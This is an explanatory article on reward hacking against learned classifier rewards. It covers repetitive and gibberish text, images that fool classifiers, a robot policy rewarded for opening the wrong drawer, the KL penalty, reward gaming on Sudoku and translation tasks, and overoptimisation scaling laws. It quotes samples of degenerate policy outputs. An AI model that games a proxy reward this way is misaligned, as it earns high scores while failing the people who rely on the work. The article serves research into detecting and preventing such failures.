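# Meaningless outputs that score well on a classifier reward, and what repetition and gibberish filters can and cannot fix

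## What a classifier reward is and how training against it goes wrong

A classifier reward is a training signal that one learned model computes by judging the outputs of another. Developers use these rewards when they want something that no simple program can check, such as a helpful answer or a natural-looking picture. The model being trained is called the policy. The judging model gives each output a class probability, a numerical score or a yes/no verdict, and training changes the policy so that later outputs score higher.

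The score stands in for the intended goal, which is what the developers want from the outputs. When the two differ, an output can score high without serving the goal. We call such an output, or a type of such outputs, an exploit. Some exploits are degenerate, meaning they have no useful content. Examples are one phrase repeated over and over, incoherent strings of words, and a near-empty reply. Other exploits read well but don't do what the developers wanted.

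Researchers call the wider phenomenon reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use r* for the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and r̃ for the proxy reward used in training. They call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation steadily moves the policy's probability towards outputs that maximise r̃ while r* gets worse. Bad outputs that also score badly are a different kind of failure, which includes much of the repetitive text that appears in training.

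### From labelled examples to a reward

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. To build one that recognises favourable film reviews, developers collect reviews and have people label each as positive or negative. For a text x, the function computes a number s(x), which the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts into the probability that the review is positive. Developers then adjust the parameters in small steps to raise the probability of the correct label across the collection. The classifier also assigns probabilities to texts unlike those in the collection, even though no such texts were used to fit it.

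Most chat systems need a finer judgement than positive or negative, so their labels are usually comparisons in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a scalar score r. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that response A beats response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so a score has no natural zero and no ceiling. A third kind of classifier reward comes from an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade outputs, often with a yes or no.

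To turn any of these classifiers into a reward, developers usually freeze it, run it on each new output, and train the model to increase the classifier's score.

### How a search raises the score

In the simplest method, best-of-n selection, the policy generates n candidates, the classifier scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change. With n = 100, the chosen output typically scores in the top one or two per cent of what the policy normally writes.

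Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. At each step the policy produces a batch of outputs, the classifier scores them, and an update makes the above-average outputs more probable and the below-average ones less so. The updated policy then produces the next batch. After thousands of steps, it may write things that the original model would almost never have written.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, changes them at random, discards the low scorers and repeats the process with the survivors. It needs only the classifier's scores, not a language model or access to the classifier's internals. Unless someone adds a constraint, nothing keeps the candidates close to natural text or images.

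Optimisation pressure is how strongly any of these methods optimises for the score. One can measure it by the number of candidates, by training steps, or by KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. (A KL penalty reduces the policy's reward as this divergence grows.) Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, notes that reinforcement learning typically moves much further in KL than best-of-n does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers, so that every proxy score could be checked against a known truth. For a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-n both to improve the outputs and to spoil them. The relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for both, so the choice of method may matter less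 than the difference in KL suggests.

### An illustration with a praise word

In an invented example, developers want short, readable, favourable film reviews, and their sentiment classifier just adds up word weights. "Wonderful" counts +2.0, "moving" +1.2, "dull" −1.8, and every other word 0. The ten-word review "A dull first hour, then a moving and wonderful finale" has a sum of s = 1.4, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.80. The word "wonderful" written ten times has s = 20, which gives a probability about two billionths below 1.

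Ten copies of "wonderful" get the highest possible score, because the total is a sum over ten positions and "wonderful" is the only word that contributes the maximum of 2.0. Any search that keeps going will therefore end there. Best-of-16 from an ordinary language model would probably return a gushing but usable review, because none of the sixteen candidates would be ten copies of one word. Reinforcement learning would move from one use of "wonderful" to two, then three, and so on, because each addition raises the score. An evolutionary search that starts from the review above needs nine successful swaps.

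The classifier could still do very well on real reviews, because people who write "wonderful" mostly did like the film, and no reviewer writes it ten times in a row. Modern classifiers are neural networks that do more than add up words, so repetition is not necessarily their highest-scoring input. But their highest-scoring input can still be a kind of text that nobody labeled.

### Why held-out accuracy says little about the highest scores

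Developers normally check a classifier on held-out data, which are labelled examples that weren't used to fit it. Accuracy is the share of these examples on which the classifier agrees with the label. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs that the model puts in the same order as the true reward. Both measures are averages over a particular distribution of examples. A search for high scores doesn't sample evenly from that distribution, because it selects outputs with extreme scores.

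Suppose one output in 10,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest output. A held-out set of 1,000 examples from the same source will contain no such exploit about 90% of the time, and when it does contain one, the mistake lowers measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A best-of-n search with n = 50,000 will find at least one exploit in more than 99% of runs, and whenever it finds one, it will select an exploit as its output. Reinforcement learning can start producing exploits after fewer samples, because once the policy samples an exploit, the next update makes it more common.

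This arithmetic overstates the classifier's reliability when the policy's outputs stop resembling the held-out examples, as they usually do under strong optimisation. Once the outputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training data, superficial correlates of quality dominate the score, as Wang and colleagues describe. Reward models depend on their data even in theory. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a derivation in which the best possible reward model, with unlimited data, still depends on which policy wrote the responses that people compared. A reward model therefore becomes out of date if the policy changes enough.

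Experiments also suggest that a reward model's high accuracy is only weak evidence that the resulting policy will be good, although low accuracy is still a bad sign. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the largest reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, was nearly as accurate as a single human. Human labellers also judged summaries from policies that had been optimised against a reward model to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse. (Those policies used an earlier version of the reward model, so the accuracy and the failure were not measured on exactly the same system.) *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models and found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

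Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data, which a held-out set can detect. In over-optimisation, the proxy score keeps rising while the real objective first improves and then declines, and a held-out set collected before training can't detect that decline. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that comes closer to a suitable test. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and tracked its score on the other. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Even this test probably overstates the policy's quality, since two reward models trained on the same kind of data are likely to share some blind spots.

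### Three causes of repetitive text

Repetition looks much the same whatever caused it, so a log full of repeated phrases is not by itself evidence of reward hacking.

One possible cause, shown in the illustration, is that the classifier gives the repetition a high score and training produces more of it. Of the three causes, only this one is an exploit. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's catalogue of failed training runs, lists its signs: the reward stays flat or climbs, KL divergence rises, the text turns into nonsense or loops, and the score from a judge not used in training falls, usually between steps 50 and 150. The step counts are one engineer's rules of thumb, but the divergence between the reward and the judge's score is a useful sign.

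Repetition can also appear when training collapses, even if the reward doesn't favour it. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained two small models to solve mathematics problems with shorter chains of reasoning, using a program to check the answers. Both runs went well until the reasoning had shrunk by a factor of about 1.6, at step 355 in one and step 455 in the other. Then the length jumped to the permitted maximum, accuracy fell to zero and the output became pure repetition. The method penalised excess length only in correct answers, so the reward did not discourage looping wrong answers, but it did not favour them over short wrong ones either. The paper's remark that this output "minimizes the immediate negative reward" therefore makes the repetition sound more like an exploit than it was.

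Training can also collapse when nothing is wrong with the reward. Many training systems use one program to generate text and another to compute the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token (the word or word fragment a language model produces at each step). *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports an experiment that removed these differences and changed nothing else. With the differences in place, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward dropped from 0.574 to 0.255; without them, it reached 0.753. These reward curves show the collapse but not what the generated text looked like.

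The remaining cause is language models' own tendency to loop, which doesn't depend on a reward. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose outputs it had learned to imitate looped in 4%. Part of the paper's explanation is that a model can become more likely to go back over old ground when it can't identify the useful next step. Suppose the training text takes a useful next step 70% of the time and goes back over old ground 30% of the time, but the model can't tell which of five candidate steps is the useful one. It then gives each candidate 14%, so going back becomes the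 single most probable choice, and greedy decoding always takes it.

A repetition loop tends to strengthen once it starts. Experiments in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) show that a token's probability rises almost steadily each time it is repeated. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave a language model the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82% led to repetition under greedy decoding. Their models were small and old by current standards, so the rate may differ in newer ones. They also found that identical repeated text could come from different internal mechanisms, depending on what preceded it.

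The related term "mode collapse" adds to the confusion. It means that a policy narrows to a few near-identical outputs, whether or not they score well. Each output may read normally on its own. Maximising reward alone encourages this narrowing even when the reward is right, because the optimal policy puts all probability on the single best output. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the narrowing as a separate problem from a misspecified reward, although more frequent repetition is one symptom of the narrowing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring outputs one at a time will not reveal mode collapse, because each output may be good on the measured dimensions.

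One cause can also lead to another. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps and a program that checked answers. For the first 360 steps, the program marked the repetitive responses wrong, and they did no damage. From step 361, it marked some long, highly repetitive responses correct. The policy was now rewarded for repeating itself, so a harmless habit became an exploit, and training collapsed within five updates.

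In a borderline case, a model appended endless garbled text to its answers under a loose formatting rule. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes this as exploiting the rule, but the reward stayed flat as the text grew, which suggests that the rule allowed the garbled text without rewarding it. A stricter rule requiring responses to end after their final closing tag prevented the growth.

A developer can usually tell the causes apart with a few checks. They can score the repetitive text and ordinary answers to the same prompt to see whether the classifier scores the repetitive text higher. They can also sample from the model as it was before training, with the same decoding settings, to see whether it already produced loops. If it didn't, and the reward fell as the loops spread, collapse is the more likely explanation.

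When the classifier does favour such text, the usual defence is a repetition or gibberish filter, a rule or model that rejects or penalises repetitive or incoherent outputs. Rejecting those outputs changes which ones can score highest, but it does not change the scores of the rest. Every case, from images to the reward models of 2026, therefore raises two questions: what did the classifier reward, and did the outputs that passed the defence serve the intended goal?

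## Unrecognisable images that classifiers label with confidence

Exploits are easiest to see in pictures, because anyone can tell whether a high-scoring image matches its label. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would assign to a given category with high confidence. They hoped the results would be recognisable, but most looked like television static or abstract patterns. The classifiers they tested are now outdated, and their scores don't show what a current image model would do. The experiment still matters as an early example of a pattern that recurs in later work with text and robots: a search finds useless outputs that score high, and a repair aimed at those outputs works in some settings and fails in others.

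### The search and its results

Nguyen and colleagues used two networks. LeNet, trained on the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in MNIST, sorts such images into ten classes and misclassified 0.94% of test images. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its first choice was wrong 42.6% of the time, which was close to the best results of the period. For each image, both networks output one probability per class, and the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a class is the network's confidence in it.

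The search used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks a stored image at random, alters it at random and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image gets a higher confidence for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored image.

Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts as random noise and mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A single mutation to the network can change the whole picture, and CPPNs tend to produce symmetry and repetition.

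CPPNs can produce recognisable pictures. On the website PicBreeder, people bred such pictures by repeatedly selecting the images they liked, and AlexNet's top label for the results was often related to the name the breeder chose. When selection was based on the classifier's confidence instead, the pictures were mostly unrecognisable, so the encoding alone can't explain the failure.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
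|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly, so a typical CPPN image scored about as well as one of those photographs. The direct encoding did much worse against AlexNet, but the search still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

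The high-scoring images often contained a feature that distinguishes the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many of the CPPN images repeated one such feature many times. The encoding caused some of this repetition, but the repetition also raised the score. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, AlexNet's confidence fell slightly in many images.

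Studies disagree about how unrecognisable the images are. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 of the CPPN images, each with AlexNet's label and a random alternative. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement when people had to choose among all 48 labels: about 10%, against 2% by chance. A few images, such as a chain-link fence, did look like their class. In a new experiment with ten of the images, the wrong labels shared colours or shapes with the picture, and agreement was only 28.5%, against 25% by chance. Most of the images seem to contain hints of their class, but not enough for a person to name the object.

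### Adding the images to training as an extra class

An obvious fix is to train the classifier on the images it mislabelled. Nguyen and colleagues added the CPPN images to the training set under a new "fooling" class, trained a new network on the enlarged set and ran the search again. Developers have since tried similar fixes on language-model judges and reward models.

The repair failed for digits. The second network's median confidence in the new images was 97.42%. The median fell to 72.52% for the fourth network but was back up to 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though about a quarter of the training set consisted of fooling images by then. The error rate on real digits stayed near 1% throughout, so it didn't reveal the failure.

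For a classifier trained on photographs, one round of retraining cut the median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retraining used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of images in an ordinary ImageNet class. Without that imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how easily a network can tell CPPN images from the real data. Photographs look quite unlike smooth computed patterns, but an MNIST digit is only a few simple strokes on a plain background. They tested the retrained AlexNet on 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of CPPN images, including recognisable ones. If the goal had been recognisable pictures in that style, this defence would have rejected nearly two-thirds of the good examples. The second search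 again used CPPN images, so the drop to 11.7% is evidence of resistance only to that kind of image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar test with random noise. They trained a digit classifier until it made no errors on noise images, with no loss of accuracy on real digits. Then they changed every pixel of a noise image slightly, in the direction that raised the probability of some digit, and this single step fooled the classifier again. Training on random noise had not taught it to reject noise that had been optimised.

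Combining classifiers helped somewhat, at least with photographs. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that scored well on the average confidence of three different ImageNet networks. After 4,000 generations the median confidence was 65.2%, but images for 231 classes still reached 90% or more.

### Why learning boundaries leaves room for such images

Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a discriminative classifier, which learns p(y|X), the probability of label y given image X, only has to find boundaries that separate the training images of one class from those of the others. The region it labels "starfish" can then contain a vast number of images that look nothing like a starfish, because no training example taught the network to exclude them.

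Confidence can also rise as an image moves away from the boundary, even if it moves away from the real examples too. In the invented film-review classifier, which is linear, each extra "wonderful" raised confidence while making the text less like a real review. Many neural networks are made up of linear pieces. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always give high-confidence predictions far enough from their training data.

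The main objection is that learning class boundaries doesn't by itself make a classifier easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to several digit classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A neural network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A simple linear model made errors on 59.8%, so the problem isn't specific to deep networks. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near certain learned points, made none. RBF networks also separate classes, but they are protected because their confidence falls away from the data. They generalise poorly, though, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not get deep versions to fit their training data well.

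These results correct the hypothesis more than they refute it, since they also place the problem far from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the networks' nearly linear behaviour. They explained adversarial examples the same way, meaning images that people still recognise correctly after a small change has made the classifier wrong. For adversarial examples, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found instead that the changes that fool a network follow unusually non-linear directions. That finding is about images close to real ones, so it does not overturn the results on noise.

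Nguyen and colleagues suggested discounting the classifier's confidence when a generative model gives the image a low probability, p(X), but they could not yet test this. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found a serious problem with the approach in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained generative models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued for checking whether an image's likelihood is typical of real data, since it can be suspiciously high as well as too low. Their test caught several of the hard cases but not all.

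*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a newer version of the extra class, built into the network's final layer. It proves that, in piecewise linear networks, this class dominates the original ones as an input moves far enough from the data. The proof doesn't cover exploits that lie close to ordinary examples, and these exploits are harder to notice.

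### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such an exploit in a policy that controls a robot arm. The reward comes from Robometer, a model that takes eight video frames and a written instruction and returns the probability that the robot succeeded. The robot was instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a simulator recorded what actually happened in each attempt. Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure when the robot fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer, which is already partly open, at least 20 mm further. This looks competent on video, and no check for incoherent movement would reject it.

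Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it on different rewards and tested each copy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Training reward | Task success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
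| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last row is a control in which the reward is correct. Success rose there too, but the small change in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error, so the visual rewards caused the increase in those failures. Wrong-object failures also rose on a physical robot, from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, with 120 trials per condition. A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

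Successes and wrong-object failures rise together because both replace attempts that achieve almost nothing, which made up 69% of the original policy's attempts and scored low. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. When optimisation is weak, an outcome therefore becomes more common if and only if its average score is above the overall average.

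In a simplified case where every attempt earns the average score for its outcome (about 0.18 for the remaining failures) and β is 0.5, the multipliers are 3.6 for successes, 3.4 for wrong-object failures and 1.4 for the rest. Success rises from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the remaining failures fall from 69% to 47%. Real training also creates new behaviour, which this formula leaves out.

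Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure from the original policy, Robometer scored the success higher with probability 0.850. The probability was only 0.539, barely better than chance, when the failure involved the wrong object. But only 72 of the 424 failures were of this kind, and the probability for the other 352 was 0.914, which kept the overall figure high. Robometer's scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

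Success can also fall if the exploit receives the highest scores and optimisation is strong enough to reach them. In a restricted version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. In one run of this version, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

Luo and colleagues also used the explanation to make correct predictions about a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube next to a nearly identical decoy. The original policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one position. They predicted that decoy stacks would increase only if the decoy stood in that favoured position. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that position and fell from 18% to zero in two other arrangements.

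Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can run before training. Developers let the original policy make some attempts, label the outcomes, and see whether any specific failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the nine predictions after training. Someone has to have thought of the failure already, because a person or a simulator has to label it.

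Stopping training earlier would only have limited the damage, because wrong-object failures had increased at every checkpoint. A filter that set the reward to zero whenever an object outside the instruction moved more than 1 mm did worse. Training with it cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, because 85 of the original policy's 88 successes had also moved another drawer more than 1 mm.

In the repair that worked, the simulator returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position after each attempt, then rendered the frames again and passed them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and accidental nudges weren't penalised. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the correct reward. Luo and colleagues tested this on two tasks, and it requires a simulator that can move objects back after an attempt.

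## Text trained on learned preference scores, and the KL penalty

The fix for the robot relied on a simulator that could return a drawer to its starting position. Most writing tasks have no such simulator. Early work on training language models with learned rewards instead penalized the policy for drifting away from ordinary text.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a book excerpt for 24 tokens, cheerfully in one task and with vivid description in the other. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, labellers picked the best of four outputs, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original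 language model's outputs.

Ziegler and colleagues also ran a version of the cheerful task with no people involved. The reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews, and the score was the log odds that a text was positive. Trained on this score alone, the policy wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Two samples for the same prompt were identical, so the policy had also undergone mode collapse. They then added an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs. The two samples now differed, but both were still gibberish, and both contained "Love this ride instantly".

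The classifier's training had not required it to distinguish meaningful text from nonsense. The human labellers also had a narrow task, since they were instructed to judge style. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### What the penalty charges for

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives output y for prompt x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before this training. The policy is trained on the penalised reward

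R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the log ratio is the KL divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The penalty has two parts. The term −β log π(y|x) is an entropy bonus, much like the one that failed to restore coherence. The other term, β log π_ref(y|x), favours text that the reference model finds probable, and this is what keeps the output looking like language.

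An example with invented scores shows how large the KL penalty on a gibberish string can be. Suppose the reference model gives each token in a 24-token string a probability of 1/50,257, as if it were drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token then contributes log 50,257 ≈ 10.8 nats, so a policy that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence of about 260 nats. A second policy might write only the top-scoring thousandth of the reference model's continuations. Its KL divergence would be log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, and its average score would be about 3.4 if scores followed a standard normal distribution. The table compares the two policies at β = 0.1 and β = 0.03, the values that Ziegler and colleagues used for news and Reddit summaries, and gives the gibberish a score of 15.

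| Policy | Average score | KL divergence | Penalised reward, β = 0.1 | Penalised reward, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best thousandth of its continuations | 3.4 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Always the gibberish string | 15 | 260 | −11 | 7.2 |

With the stronger penalty, the gibberish would need a score of about 28.7 to beat the fluent policy. With the weaker one, 11 is enough. (Fluent policies that select even harder would raise both figures somewhat.)

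A small increase in a gibberish string's score can take the optimal policy from almost never producing the string to almost always producing it. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β). If β is 0.1 and every other output scores 0, a gibberish score of 25 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 against the string, and a score of 27 gives about the same odds in its favour. Actual training may never find the string, because the original model would practically never sample it. The policy has to reach it through intermediate texts that also score well.

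The KL penalty compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a text, without checking whether the text means anything. A true sentence with an unusual name can therefore be penalized more than a bland false one. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the log ratio is zero for every output, including gibberish. An output is penalized only when the policy makes it more probable than it was under the reference model. If the reference model already tends to loop, the penalty does not train the policy to stop.

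Repetition also incurs a smaller KL penalty than random gibberish. Suppose a random five-token phrase repeats until the 24 tokens run out, and the reference model gives each token after the first five a probability of 0.9. The total KL is then about 56 nats instead of 260. At β = 0.1, the penalty falls from 26 to 5.6, well below a score of 15.

The KL penalty on any one string y is at most −β log π_ref(y|x), because the policy's probability can't exceed 1. The reward model's score has no upper limit, so a large enough score will always outweigh the penalty. How often such scores occur depends on how heavy the tail of the reward model's errors is.

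### Fluent outputs that nobody wanted

A coding error gave Ziegler and colleagues an accidental test of the KL penalty. The error flipped the sign of the reward, but training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even from innocent prompts, which the researchers described as "not gibberish but maximally bad".

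The summarisation runs had no such bug, but their policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The copies were mostly accurate (26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries), so they had some value. But the researchers had wanted good summaries, and the labels partly reflected something easier to check, which neither a KL penalty nor a gibberish filter can correct.

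*Learning to summarize from human feedback* improved the labelling. The researchers trained their labellers, kept in touch with them through a shared chat room and collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The resulting reward model was sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

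In the experiment where heavy optimisation made the summaries worse, the researchers varied the KL penalty to control the amount of optimisation. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. The paper includes summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats. Over 48 tokens, the task's length limit, that is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was around 180 times as probable under this policy as under the original model.

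One summary of a post about a workplace included the phrase "negatively effecting productivity both personally and company effort thoghtwise?" and ended with "pls halp". The same phrases recur in summaries of different posts, including "stubbornly postponees" and "despite tried reasonable compromise offer". According to the paper, the summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts, so they weren't degenerate in the way the "easily easily easily" text was. A filter that looks for repetition within a single output would probably pass them, because most of the repetition is across outputs.

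The same problem occurs with rewards that are not learned. When the researchers optimised ROUGE, an older formula that counts word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

### Three sources of reward error

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trace high scores for bad text to labelling mistakes, accidental correlations in the labelled data, and kinds of text that the labelled data don't cover. Their models were small even for the time, and they present the experiments as proof that the problem can occur, without estimating how common it is.

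Pang and colleagues tested each source with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. The policy received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a grid and had to write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. They planted a different flaw in the classifier's training data each time.

| Source of error | Planted flaw | Classifier's test accuracy | Result of training the policy |
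|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistakes | 500 of 1,000,000 grids were invalid, ended in 7 and had the label "valid"; no other grid ended in 7 | 99.3% | Reward above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of grids valid |
| Accidental correlation | 99.9% of invalid grids had a repeated number among the last nine | 99.9% | Grids without such a repeat earned high rewards, and 92.8% of them were invalid |
| Missing coverage | Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | Reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of grids valid |

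In the experiment with labelling mistakes, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct completions. Pang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the grids labelled "valid", mistakes included, and 74.7% of its grids were valid. Imitation reproduces a rare error about as often as it occurs in the data, whereas reinforcement learning makes the error common because it gets the same reward as a correct answer and is much easier to produce.

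The experiment on missing coverage shows that a classifier can be accurate on test data but unreliable during training. The classifier accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, as its training data did. It accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in other numbers.

Pang and colleagues illustrate accidental correlations in language with a hypothetical case in which every translation containing "united nations" in the labelled data happens to be good. A translation model might then learn to produce the phrase almost every time, surrounded by gibberish. They observed something similar in an experiment. They trained a classifier on expert annotations of Chinese-to-English translations to predict whether each token was free of errors, and used its predictions as the reward. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, and by the end of training, more than three-quarters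 of the policy's translations contained an ellipsis. The policy's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, never exceeded 21.0, while a model trained only by imitation reached 23.1.

In other runs, each with a newly trained classifier, the favoured text was "conduct" or "in accordance with". One translation said that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. Pang and colleagues suspected that suppressing particular tokens would only make the policy switch to others, possibly less obvious ones. The separate runs make this plausible but don't prove it, since nobody blocked the ellipsis and continued training against the same classifier. All these translation runs used a KL penalty.

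Two further experiments concern gaps in the reward classifier's training data. In one, the policy had to write a summary that agreed with every article in a set, and a faithfulness classifier supplied the reward. Its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens, but more than 90% of the trained policy's summaries were two tokens or shorter. Such a short summary contradicts none of the articles, so the classifier's faithfulness score was arguably correct, but the summary gives the reader no information.

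In the other, the reward was BLEURT, a learned translation metric whose training data contained almost no highly repetitive text. On long passages, the policy's translations became more repetitive as their BLEURT score rose, even with a large β. Translations in which more than 40% of three-token sequences were repeats scored 42.7 on average, and those with less than 20% scored 42.3. BLEURT did not penalize repetition, but the difference is so small that the model's own tendency to loop, rather than exploitation of the metric, may explain much of the increase. Pang and colleagues also note that repetitive and very short outputs can be probable under the reference model. A KL penalty is weakest against such outputs.

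### Proxy scores against gold scores

The gold reward model that replaced human labellers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxy reward models on them, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell in both kinds of search, while the proxy score kept going up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed

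R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

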